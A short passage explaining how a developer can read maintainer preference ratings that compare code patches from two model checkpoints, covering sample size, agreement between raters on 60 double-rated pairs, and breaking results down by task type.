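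If the maintainers are evenly split, collecting more ratings is rarely worthwhile, because reliably distinguishing a true preference of 51% from 50% would take about 19,600 comparisons. The 60 pairs with second ratings are more informative. If the two maintainers agreed on only about half of them, they probably couldn't tell the patches apart or were judging by different standards. If they agreed on 50 of the 60, the patches differ in ways that maintainers recognise, and step 600 is better on some tasks and worse on others. The developer should then check the results by task type, because the later training may have improved bug fixes while making new features worse.
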